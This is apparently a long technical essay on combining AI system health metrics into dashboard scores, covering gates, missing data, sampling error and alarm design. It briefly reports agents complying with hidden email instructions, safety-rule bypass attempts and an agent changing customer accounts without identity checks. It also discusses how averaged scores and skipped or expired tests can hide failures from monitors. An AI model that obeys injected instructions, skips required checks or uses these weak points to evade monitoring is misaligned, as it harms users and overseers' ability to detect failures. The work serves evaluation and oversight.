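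When Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks, five of the 45 scores were exactly 30, which they identify as capped values. GPT-5 was capped on two tasks, one with instructions hidden in an email and one with an attempt to bypass its safety rules. The cap prevented masking within each task, but averaging across tasks masked these failures again. GPT-5 still averaged 80.6 because its other seven scores averaged 95.0.

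AgentAudit also gave bad verdicts to some runs with high scores. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 on the email task, yet its behaviour was classified as "Unsafe_Compliance", meaning that the model understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 received the same verdict on a travel-planning task with scores of 91 and 90, although that task was a control without any attack. Either the scores were too high or the classification was wrong, and the results don't show which. Each model did each task only once, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models under test.

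*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) uses a gate in AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks a record of the agent's actions against them. Seven evaluators each give a score from 0 to 100. Critical evaluators have a weight of 3, important ones 2 and low-priority ones 1. The total is the weighted average or the lowest critical score, whichever is lower. Two evaluators are always critical. One checks the agent's replies against the output rules, and the other checks whether the agent followed the expected plan. A third becomes critical when the agent reaches the wrong outcome.

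In one example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancels the right ones, so it gets full marks on the original benchmark. Its total under AgentPex is 85, which is its score for output, where the evaluator found four minor faults of style. The agent also skipped a check that the cancellations had worked, and broke its rules by repeatedly writing to the customer while calling a tool, but these faults did not set the total. A gate can therefore let a trivial fault set the total if it falls under a critical heading.

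Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 records from three older models. o4-mini had the highest average total, at 62.9, but it was the only model that changed customers' accounts without the required identity check, which it did seven times. Rules about the order of steps, such as this one, belong to an evaluator that is important but not critical, and o4-mini averaged 80.6 on that evaluator, well above the other two models. If a component score already hides a failure, no rule for combining the scores can reveal it.

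The insurer has the same problem in January, when its average attack success rate conceals that hidden instructions work half the time. If the security score were based on that attack type alone, the gate would give 50 instead of 89.6, and the system would already be out of green. Steinle criticises a public leaderboard for averaging across different characteristics, but considers plain averaging reasonable for datasets that test the same one. Attack types are an exception, because averaging them can hide one that often succeeds.

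### Leaving safety out of the overall average

A builder can also keep a critical component out of the average and report it separately. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, do this with twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency: does the agent get the same result, take similar steps and use similar resources each time?
- Robustness: does it cope with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions?
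- Predictability: does its stated confidence match how often it succeeds?
- Safety: how often does it break rules, and how severe are the violations?

The overall reliability score is the plain average of the first three groups. The safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E(\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}),$$

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out because severe violations are rare, so an average would conceal them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. In an average of all four groups, that harm would cost it just a quarter of a point out of 100.

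One proposal is to score safety separately and treat any deterioration in it as a breach of a hard constraint. But the safety score is still an average, so an agent that commits minor violations on 4% of its tasks gets 0.99, the same as the agent that failed catastrophically. An organisation that wants to rule out severe harm would have to set a separate limit on severe violations.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 checked tasks from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

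Reliability improved much less than accuracy. Over the 24 months, it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models performed well when tools failed, but many still did worse when instructions were reworded. In recent models, stated confidence matched actual success noticeably better.

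An overall score that gave accuracy 40% of the weight would therefore have risen over these two years even where consistency did not. High consistency can also hide low accuracy. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, its outcome consistency is measured as $(2p-1)^2$, so an agent that always fails scores a perfect 1. The reliability score is therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy.

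The study covers only two benchmarks with one set-up for each, uses a language model to judge safety, and does not test attacks. Rabanser and colleagues also call their choice of metrics and formulas subjective. The study is good evidence that accuracy cannot substitute for the other components, but it does not test whether people make better decisions when safety is reported as a separate figure.

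### Five rules in a modelled comparison

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) directly compares combining rules for grading the independence of AI agent audits. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. This gives $4^3 = 64$ possible combinations of grades.

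For each combination, a formula gives the probability that the audit finds and reports a fault that the audited system missed. The formula multiplies the probability that the auditor catches the fault by the probability that it reports what it finds, and sets the result to zero if the evidence is too weak to show the fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated this for four kinds of fault and took the lowest result, because an attacker would choose the fault that is hardest to detect. They then put these worst cases and the combined grades on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them.

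| Rule | Combined grade too high | Combined grade too low |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.2% of combinations | 4.7% |
| Minimum | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product of the three grades | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| 1 for top grades on all three, otherwise 0 | 0% | 35.9% |

The fifth rule, a weighted sum, gave too high a score in 90.6% of combinations. One example is an audit with top grades for control and technology but only grade 1 for evidence, because the operator could rewrite the logs. The mean gives this audit 0.78, although the audit would miss two of the four kinds of fault entirely. The minimum gives it 0.33, which is much closer but still too high.

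The rules hardly differed in how well they ranked the audits. The rank correlation with the worst case was 0.69 for the minimum, 0.68 for the mean and 0.71 for the product. In this model, averaging does little harm when someone only wants to compare audits, but it seriously misleads anyone who relies on the level of the score.

The comparison was calculated from assumed values, without any auditor or real fault. The formula also favours cautious rules, because a zero in any factor makes the product zero. When Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that an agent reviewing itself reports 20% of what it finds instead of nothing, the mean ranked the worst cases better than the minimum did (0.68 against 0.58).

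They defend the minimum by arguing that an audit is only as strong as the weakest of its three properties if an attacker can defeat it through any one of them. This reasoning applies well to different attacks on a single system, because a fraudster picks the one that works. It applies less well to the four components of a health score, since nobody chooses between exploiting the insurer's drift and exploiting its accuracy on ordinary claims.

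### Objections to the minimum

The minimum depends only on the lowest component. If accuracy had also fallen from 96 to 40 in April, the insurer's minimum would have stayed at 30. The lowest component may also be the least important. A summer rise in travel claims could raise PSI to 0.15 and lower the minimum to 40 without causing any more wrong decisions. The insurer can avoid this by using a gate and leaving drift out of the critical components. To register a second failure, it can show the two lowest scores with their names, or use the second-lowest score to rank systems whose lowest scores are equal.

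Measurement noise also makes the minimum too low. Suppose all four components have a true score of 90, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest measured score is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the true score, so it averages about 85. It falls below 80 in about 9% of months, compared with 2% for any one component. With ten components, the average shortfall would be 1.54 standard deviations, so adding components makes the system appear worse.

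AgentPex probably shows the same effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total averaged 57.6, while its lowest average on the four evaluators for which Sharma and colleagues give results was 59.2. The average total can fall below every evaluator's average because a different evaluator can set the total on each task.

This shortfall is largest when the true scores are equal and almost disappears when one is far below the rest. In April, security is 60 points below the next component, so it will be the lowest reading every time and its errors will average out. The bias therefore causes false alarms in healthy systems but doesn't hide failures. With only two critical components in the gate, the shortfall from their readings falls to 0.56 standard deviations, and running four times as many independent test cases halves the standard deviation.

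A single faulty measurement can also control the minimum. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects the minimum for this reason. It rates a model's reasoning without knowing the right answer and uses a weighted geometric mean, because every component represents necessary evidence. In its example, the arithmetic mean stays at about 0.68 when one component is zero, while the geometric mean approaches zero smoothly. The objection is fair, but any rule that reacts strongly to a real failure will also react strongly to a faulty reading that looks like one. Missing a real failure usually does far more harm than checking a suspicious reading, so the risk of a faulty reading is a reason to repeat the test before acting on the score.

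The choice of scale causes more lasting trouble. On the scale from 92% to 98%, accuracy already scores 33.3 in January, so the insurer's lowest score would fall only from 33.3 to 30 by April. If the organisation instead bases the end points on when it would take the system out of use, the lowest score shows how close the system is to that point.

### Which rule for which purpose

The organisation should set a pass mark for each critical component and let a system enter or stay in use only if it meets all of them. The EU AI Act likewise sets separate duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues for this approach when each condition prevents a different kind of failure, because a good result on one then gives no protection against another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies such a rule to test results for AI agents,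 and counts a result as trusted only if it passes four checks. For instance, the score must hold up when someone grades the work again and be stable across repeated runs. The paper also reports the four results separately, because a wrong answer and an unstable score call for different responses.

Lonkar adds that the test should use an upper confidence bound for the error rate rather than the measured rate. If 10 of the insurer's 100 test attacks succeed, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 16%, which meets a limit of 20%. If 15 succeed, the bound is about 22% and the system fails, although the measured rate is below the limit. Even a test without any errors has a bound above zero. With $n$ independent cases and no errors, the bound is

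$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

so showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases go wrong takes about 2,995 cases without an error. Related cases, such as invoices on the same template, provide less evidence than their number suggests. For attacks, the bound covers only chance variation within the types that the testers chose.

To rank systems, the organisation can first remove those that miss a pass mark and then compare the rest by weighted average. A high score can then offset a low one with little harm, because every remaining system is acceptable on the critical components and managers have agreed to the trade-offs that the weights set. If they want to favour balanced systems, they can use the geometric mean, provided each scale has a meaningful zero. The plain minimum is a poor choice for ranking because it can't separate two systems with the same lowest score.

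The weighted average is also more useful than the gate for following a trend. If the insurer left its security problem unfixed while accuracy fell from 96% to 80%, the gated score would stay at 30, but the average would drop from 81.4 to 75.0. However, an existing failure lowers the average too little, so the insurer needs both figures. For April, its dashboard could show "30 (security), average 81.4", with the colour based on the 30.

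## Missing, old and noisy readings, and when to raise an alarm

The insurer's dashboard can show "30 (security)" in April only if someone has run the security test. If nobody ran it because the testers were busy with another system, the software still has to put some value into the formula, and the health score depends heavily on that value.

| Treatment of the missing security reading | Security score used | Health score |
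|---|---|---|
| None needed, because the test took place | 30 | 81.4 |
| Other weights scaled up | 94.3 (implied) | 94.3 |
| January's score carried forward | 90 | 93.4 |
| January's score halved because of its age | 45 | 84.4 |
| Gap counted as zero | 0 | 75.4 |

To scale up the weights, the software divides the sum of the three known terms by their total weight:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 96 + 0.2 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 90}{0.8} = 94.3.$$

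This amounts to assuming that the missing score equals the average of the others. If that average is $m$ and the missing component has weight $w$, filling the gap with $m$ gives $(1-w)m + wm = m$. The insurer would in effect be assuming that its system resists 94% of attacks because it handles ordinary claims well. A gate doesn't help if the software leaves the missing component out of the minimum, because the gated score then also jumps from 30 to 94.3.

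US hospital ratings use this rule. As Advisory Board (2026) reports, safety of care normally has 22% of the weight, but if a hospital has no measures in a group, that group's weight is split proportionally among the others. According to Press Ganey's *2026 Stars and Public Reporting* (2026), a group needs at least three measures to count. Reweighting may be fair to a hospital with too few patients to measure, but the insurer chooses whether to test, so it benefits from skipping any test on which it expects a below-average result.

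Gaps do the most harm when they depend on the missing value itself. In the OECD handbook's example, high-income households are less likely to report their income. The handbook warns that no statistical test can detect this pattern and that most methods for filling gaps assume it is absent. Security tests are prone to it, because a team that rushes out a release may skip the test and also make the mistakes it would have found. The handbook also notes that filling a gap with a single value understates the uncertainty, and that several plausible values represent it better. But if the insurer drew those values from past tests that had never shown a collapse, the values wouldn't show one either.

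Reporting the health score as a range avoids the assumption. The security score must lie between 0 and 100, so the health score lies between 75.4 and 95.4. The system is green only if the security score is at least 23. The insurer can't tell whether it is from the other three readings, so it should show no overall score until it has run the security test.

### Expiry dates and age penalties

When the software keeps using an old reading, it hides the fact that a current one is missing. Each reading needs an expiry date, after which the software treats it as missing. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency among the field's open questions, so the insurer has to set its own limits. It might let PSI expire after two days and an audit after six weeks. A security reading should expire as soon as anyone changes the model, its instructions or its tools. Even if nothing changes, it should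 expire after a month because attackers learn new methods.

An expired reading needs to have a consequence, or a team could avoid a red status by letting the reading expire. The insurer could allow a week's grace and then treat a missing critical reading like a failed one, for instance by having staff approve every payment.

Some builders prefer a penalty that grows with age. Solozobov multiplies the value of old evidence by $e^{-\lambda\delta}$, where $\delta$ is its age and $\lambda$ sets how fast it loses value. If the insurer applied this to January's security score with a half-life of three months, that score would fall from 90 to 45 by April and the health score would be 84.4. With a half-life of a month and a half, the health score would be 79.9, just below green. The colour would therefore depend on a half-life that nobody can measure. A manager who saw 79.9 also couldn't tell whether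 the system had become worse or had gone untested, which require different responses.

Solozobov avoids this confusion by scoring the evidence separately from the system. The evidence score, from 0 to 1, is a weighted average of four properties: completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness. It also has a multiplier,

$$\min\left(1, \frac{C}{\tau_C}\right) \times \min\left(1, \frac{R}{\tau_R}\right),$$

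which lowers the result if completeness $C$ or reliability $R$ falls below its minimum $\tau$, so fresh data can't make up for missing outcomes. In a simulation with about 590,000 transactions, the score had dropped to 0.418 after 60 days without new outcomes, although nothing had drifted. Solozobov's minimum is 0.5. With concept drift the score was 0.242, but nobody can check reliability without outcomes, so an operator wouldn't have known which of the two figures applied. An age penalty can show that evidence is wearing out, but not what new evidence would reveal.

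### Sampling error

A fresh reading can still be off by chance. The insurer audits 500 decisions a month, and its accuracy rose from 94% in January to 96% in April. The 95% interval for the change, in percentage points, is

$$2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{94 \times 6}{500} + \frac{96 \times 4}{500}} = 2 \pm 2.7,$$

or −0.7 to +4.7. The system may not have improved at all. The attack success rate rose by 60 points, with an interval of roughly 49 to 71 for 100 attacks in each month. So when the health score sets one against the other, a gain that may be noise offsets a loss that is certainly real. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true two-point gain, the insurer would need about 1,900 audits a month.

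Real dashboards show the same kind of movement. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studied models that predict which US mortgages borrowers will repay early. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen loan that was repaid early above one that wasn't. Xu kept each month's actual loans and number of early repayments, but randomly chose which loans were repaid early, using a fixed relationship between the model's scores and the outcomes. For a regularly retrained model, these draws reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in the AUC from 2004 to 2015 (interval 57% to 100%) and 70% from 2016 to 2025 (48% to 100%). The intervals are wide, but most of the movement probably came from chance and changes in the loans, not from changes in how well the scores tracked outcomes.

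To carry sampling error into the health score, the insurer squares each component's standard error, multiplies it by the square of that component's weight and adds the results. The table assumes 10,000 claims for the PSI and a standard error of 2 points for robustness.

| Component | Weight | Standard error of April score | $w^2 \times \text{SE}^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
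| Robustness | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| Drift | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| Security | 0.2 | 4.6 | 0.84 |
| Total | | | 1.19 |

The standard error of the health score is $\sqrt{1.19} = 1.09$, so April's 81.4 has a 95% interval of about 79.3 to 83.5. Green starts at 80, so the insurer can't be sure of the colour. Security accounts for 71% of the variance, so quadrupling the number of attacks would narrow the interval far more than quadrupling the number of audits. The gated score of 30 has a wider interval, about 21 to 39, but all of it is far below green.

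The calculation assumes independent errors. If the testers use the same cases for accuracy and robustness, the insurer can instead resample the cases, recompute the whole score a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results. Resampling also works for gates and for scales that stop at 0. Both methods leave out errors that more data of the same kind wouldn't reduce, such as the error from never testing a type of attack.

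Another such error is a change in the judge, the AI model that grades the outputs. To detect this, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes that the monitoring team keep a fixed set of answers that people have graded and have the current judge regrade some of them at regular intervals. The live system can't affect these answers, so if their grades change, the judge has changed. When Li replaced one version of a judge with another, the check detected the change in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which also distorted the live system's scores, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The insurer could do the same with a few dozen old attack transcripts.

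### One alarm or four

Simple statistics would have revealed the April failure, since security fell by about 11 standard errors and even the health score fell by nearly six. The insurer missed it because its only alarm was a fixed threshold of 80. For smaller failures, it matters whether the insurer sets one alarm on the average or one on each component.

Suppose four equally weighted components have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the insurer accepts a false alarm in 5% of months. The average of the four has a standard deviation of ½, and its alarm goes off when it is 1.645 of its own standard deviations below normal. If one component falls by 3, the average falls by ¾, which is 1.5 of its standard deviations. The chance of an alarm is

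$$\Phi(1.5 - 1.645) = 44\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Four separate alarms at 5% each would go off falsely in $1 - 0.95^4 = 19\%$ of months. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of alarms, which leaves 1.25% for each and moves the threshold to 2.24 standard deviations. The insurer then misses the failure only if the failing component stays above its threshold and none of the other three gives a false alarm, so the chance of an alarm is

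$$1 - \Phi(2.24 - 3) \times 0.9875^3 = 78\%.$$

If all four components fall by 1.5, the average falls by 3 of its standard deviations, and an alarm on the average detects this with probability $\Phi(3 - 1.645) = 91\%$. With a separate alarm on each component, the probability that at least one detects it is $1 - \Phi(2.24 - 1.5)^4 = 65\%$.

| What happens | Alarm on the average | Separate alarms |
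|---|---|---|
| One component falls by 3 | 44% | 78% |
| One falls by 3, the others rise by 0.5 | 19% | 78% |
| Two fall by 2 | 64% | 65% |
| All four fall by 1.5 | 91% | 65% |

An average is therefore better than separate alarms at catching a broad decline, but worse at catching a single failure. In the second row, which resembles April on a smaller scale, slight improvements in the other components more than halve the average's chance of catching the failure but hardly affect the separate alarms. The number of components matters too. If one of ten falls by 3, the average catches it 24% of the time and separate alarms catch it 68% of the time. Unequal weights make the average better at catching some failures and worse at catching others. With the insurer's weights, it would catch a fall of 3 in accuracy 73% of the time, but the same fall in security only 30% of the time.

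Statisticians who monitor many data streams have reached the same conclusion. According to *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024), the maximum of the test statistics works better in both theory and experiments when few streams change, while the sum works better when many do. For a large number of streams $d$, the boundary is around $\sqrt{d}$ affected streams. In Li's experiments, where quality dropped in only one topic, a monitor with a separate test for each topic detected the drop. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when 30% of the answers went to an expensive judge.

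Nobody knows in advance which kind of failure will come, so it makes sense to use both alarms. Zhao and Feng (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions*, combine the p-value of a sum test with that of a maximum test through

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_{\text{sum}}\right)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_{\text{max}}\right)\right].$$

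The tangent grows very fast as a p-value approaches 0, so one strong result is enough to raise an alarm. If one of the insurer's components is 3 standard deviations low and the rest are normal, the p-values are 0.067 for the sum and 0.005 for the maximum. The combined p-value is about 0.01, which is a clear alarm. Zhao and Feng's theory is for large numbers of series, so with only four components the insurer should check the false alarm rate by simulation. A simpler option is to allow a 2.5% false alarm rate for the average and another 2.5% for the set of separate alarms. Together they would catch at least 70% of the single failures and at least 85% of the broad declines in the table.

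Separate alarms also help the insurer choose a repair. Partly for this reason, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that monitoring teams should test separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance. Xu's mortgage monitors similarly separate two kinds of error that a single alarm would not have distinguished. In the data from 2016 onwards, one monitor detected that the models were mispredicting the overall number of early repayments, which a lender can fix by adjusting the predicted level. Another showed no evidence that the link between scores and outcomes had weakened beyond the agreed limit. Such a weakening would have called for a review of the model itself.

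### Many readings, checked many times

The insurer's sixty systems produce 240 readings a month. If all the systems are healthy and each reading has a 5% false alarm rate, the insurer will get about 12 false alarms a month. A Bonferroni correction for 240 readings brings the monthly chance of any false alarm below 5%, but raises the threshold to about 3.5 standard deviations. The insurer would then catch a fall of 3 standard deviations only 30% of the time.

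Limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, is more useful for deciding which systems to inspect. With a 10% limit, engineers waste at most about one inspection in ten on average, however many systems there are. The original method requires the number of tests in advance. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) addresses versions for tests that keep arriving, as they do in monitoring.

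Checking a single reading repeatedly causes the same problem over time. If an engineer tests every day at the 5% level and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and almost 100% after a year. Farran (2026) calls this a fundamental trap in *When Your Model Stops Working*. In Li's tests, a common procedure, repeating a z-test on a rolling window, gave false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

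Both Farran and Li use tests that work like a series of fair bets. Suppose the insurer starts with a stake of 1 and bets that its error rate has risen from 6% to 12%. Each wrong decision that the auditors find multiplies the stake by 0.12/0.06 = 2, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.88/0.94 = 0.936. If the error rate is still 6%, the expected multiplier is

$$0.06 \times 2 + 0.94 \times 0.936 = 1,$$

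so the insurer can't expect to gain. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone looks. If the error rate really has doubled, the logarithm of the stake grows by about 0.025 per decision. The stake reaches 20 after roughly 120 audited decisions, or a week of audits.

Statisticians call the value of such a stake an e-value. The bet has to suit the change. If the error rate rises only to 8%, this stake tends to shrink and the alarm will probably never go off, so practical methods spread the money over several bets. Farran's monitor also spreads it over every possible starting date of the change. In 10,000 simulated streams for each of three kinds of drift, it detected changes about as often as the best of seven standard detectors, but it was much slower when the drift affected only part of the input range.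 The monitor also needs true outcomes.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) derives a sequential test that uses the model's own uncertainty instead of outcomes from live data, so the test can still miss concept drift.

A guarantee that holds over time for one monitor doesn't cover several monitors at once. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) notes that its own guarantee holds for each threshold separately. E-values make it easy to combine monitors. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that the average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value, even if they depend on one another.

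Unlike a health score, this average hardly masks a failing component. Good accuracy results can delay a security alarm a little but can't cancel it, because a stake can't fall below zero. Three healthy components can at most divide the failing component's stake by four, so at worst that stake has to reach 80 instead of 20, which takes about 55 more audited decisions in the example.

### Alarm fatigue

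People who get too many false alarms stop responding to the real ones. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a large cloud operator where more than 70% of systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, partly because some thresholds were so low that normal fluctuations triggered alerts.

Drift alarms can easily end up like this. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring without any drift, using PSI with an alarm threshold of 0.2. With 50 cases a day, the alarm went off on all 30 days. With 100 cases a day it went off on 29 days on average, with 200 on 1.6 days, and with 300 on none. Small samples rarely match the reference shares exactly, and every mismatch raises PSI. If nothing has changed, the expected PSI for $B$ categories and $n$ cases is about $(B-1)/n$. For the insurer's four claim types and a batch of 30 claims, that is 0.1, which would take 40 points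 off the drift score even though nothing had drifted. With 10,000 claims it is 0.0003.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) tested several thresholds on past data. The most sensitive one caught 48% of the periods when an AI agent's performance had declined, and 58% of its alarms were real. The strictest caught only 9% of those periods, but 74% of its alarms were real.

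The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common failures are. *Health Assurance* (2023) reports that its monitoring system watched more than 250 models with an average precision of 60%, so two in five of its alarms were false. The insurer's precision could easily be lower. Suppose 5 of its 240 monthly readings reflect real drops of 3 standard deviations. Alarms at the 5% level would, on average, catch 4.6 of them and add 11.8 false alarms, a precision of 28%.

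Repeating a suspicious test immediately on fresh cases is usually better than raising the threshold. If the insurer acts only when both results are below the 5% threshold, the false alarm rate per reading drops to 0.25%. It would still catch 4.2 of the five failures, with 0.6 false alarms, so precision rises to 88%. This requires about 16 extra tests a month. The repeat has to be a new measurement, because recalculating PSI on the same claims would reproduce the same error.

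When more alarms remain than people can review, a weighted combination can help rank them. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, combined five signals about each security alert, such as its severity, its rarity and the number of other alerts on the same machine. Averaged over eight datasets, the combination ranked a real alert above a false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for severity alone. An alarm about a failed critical component should reach someone even if it ranks low.

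There is little evidence on how well any of these methods work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 gave no formal evaluation. The insurer should therefore log whether each alarm was real, along with every failure discovered without an alarm. After a year, it can use this log to calculate its alarms' precision and the share of known failures they caught.

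## Testing the score before relying on it

A builder or auditor can test a health score before anyone relies on it, without waiting the year it takes to fill an alarm log. Most of the work needs only a spreadsheet. The team should write down the pass condition for each test before running it, as Lonkar requires for acceptance limits.

### Make each component fail on paper

The tester sets one critical component to the reading at which the organisation would take the system out of use, sets all the others to 100 and recalculates the score. The tester repeats this for each critical component, and the score passes if the status leaves green every time. The others are set to 100 because they may improve while one collapses, as they did in April.

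The insurer would stop automatic payments if accuracy fell to 80% or if half of the test attacks succeeded. For robustness and drift, the table uses the readings that score 0.

| Failing component | Reading | Health score, others as in January | Health score, others at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 84.0 (green) | 92.0 (green) |
| Robustness | 0% of clean accuracy | 71.6 | 80.0 (green) |
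| Drift | PSI 0.25 | 73.6 | 80.0 (green) |
| Security | 50% of attacks succeed | 81.6 (green) | 90.0 (green) |

The weighted average fails the test. With the other readings held at their January values, it stays green through both failures that would make the insurer stop payments. With the other readings at their April values, it stays green even when 77% of attacks succeed.

A gate on accuracy and security catches the security failure, because the score can't exceed 50. But it misses the accuracy failure, since an accuracy of 80% gives a component score of 80, which is just high enough to be green. The insurer can fix this by basing the scoring scale's end points on its stopping levels, so that an accuracy of 80% scores 0.

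The tester should then repeat the test inside each component. Suppose instructions hidden in documents worked in all 20 attempts, up from 10 of 20 in January, while the other four attack types still never worked. The overall attack success rate would be 20%, and the gated score on the original scales would be 80. The system would be rated green even though one type of attack always succeeded. The insurer can pass this test by basing the security score on the most successful attack type.

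### Vary the weights

The tester next raises and lowers one weight and keeps the others in proportion. April's other three components have a weighted average of 94.25, so with a security weight of $w$ the health score is

$$94.25(1-w) + 30w = 94.25 - 64.25w.$$

The score is 84.6 at a weight of 15%, 81.4 at 20% and 78.2 at 25%. The system loses its green rating at a weight of about 22%. There, one point of accuracy is worth about 1.75 points of attack success instead of two, a difference too small for any manager to defend.

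A month passes only if its status stays the same under all the weights that the responsible managers would accept. If they would accept anything from 1.5 to 3 points of attack success, the security weight ranges from 25% down to 14%, and April fails. January passes with any weights, because all its component scores are at least 80 and so any weighted average of them is too.

If nobody can name a range, the tester can draw weights at random. With every set of weights equally likely, April falls below 80 in

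$$\frac{50^3}{66 \times 65 \times 60} = 49\%$$

of draws, where 50 is the distance from the security score to the green threshold, and 66, 65 and 60 are the distances from the security score to the other three. April's colour is therefore close to a coin toss.

Some AI benchmarks publish similar checks, with very different results. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking work, recalculated its ranking with three other scales of importance for its grading criteria, and again with each category of criteria in turn counting three times as much. GPT-5.4 came first every time, and no model moved more than one place. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) drew 10,000 sets of weights for a leaderboard that averages six tests of 4,576 language models. The leader changed in 38% of draws when all sets of weights were equally likely, and in 12% when the weights stayed close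 to equal. Removing one test that ranked the models almost exactly as another did dropped the leader to fourth place.

These checks concern rankings, but a health score has to be on the right side of a threshold. *StoreBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that run online shops, also left this untested. When it moved weight from business results to reliability, the top four models kept their places, but every model's score rose by 0.05 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of that size could move a system across a threshold without changing its rank. *StoreBench* did not recalculate how many runs passed, because it had set its pass thresholds for the original weights.

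### Vary scales, weights and combining rule together

Some choices matter only in combination, and varying one at a time can miss this. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola set out a method for this problem in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 2005. The OECD handbook, which they co-wrote, applies the method to the index of technological achievement. It lists five choices and gives each a set of options:

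- Scaling: lowest and highest values as end points, standardised values, or raw values.
- Indicators: all eight, or one left out.
- Combining rule: weighted average, geometric mean or a Condorcet ranking.
- Weighting method: budget allocation, pairwise comparison or benefit of the doubt.
- Expert: one of 20 people whose weights the calculation uses.

A computer picks one option at random for each choice, recalculates the ranking and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty comes from the builder's choices. In the handbook's analysis of 23 countries, a country moved almost three places on average from its original rank, and countries in the middle of the table moved the most. The handbook concludes that if experts disagree this much about how to build the index, it is not a robust measure of technological achievement.

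The second half of the method divides the blame. The first-order index is the correlation ratio that measures a component's influence, applied here to a choice. It gives the share of the variance that the choice causes by itself. If $Y$ is the result, the total-effect index of choice $i$,

$$S_{Ti} = \frac{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all other choices})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

also includes every combination in which the choice takes part. The total effects can add up to more than 1, because each combination counts towards all the choices in it.

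| Choice | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|
| Combining rule | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Scaling | 0.000 | 0.008 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.50, so half of the variance comes from interactions between the choices. The Netherlands, for example, ranked well under the geometric mean with weights from budget allocation, and badly under the Condorcet ranking with weights from pairwise comparison. The ranking became much steadier when the handbook fixed the combining rule as a weighted average. The handbook therefore advises agreeing on the rule first.

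The insurer has few enough options to check every combination. Three accuracy scales (0% to 100%, 80% to 100% and 92% to 98%), two sets of weights (the current ones and equal ones) and three rules for combining the measures (weighted average, geometric mean and minimum) make 18 versions of the score. The green threshold of 80 applies only to the original scale, so the insurer should compare whether the system was worse in April than in January under each version.

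It was worse in 16 of the 18 cases. Both exceptions use the 92% to 98% scale and the current weights, one with the weighted average and the other with the geometric mean.

| Choice | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy scale | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Weights | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Combining rule | 0.06 | 0.38 |

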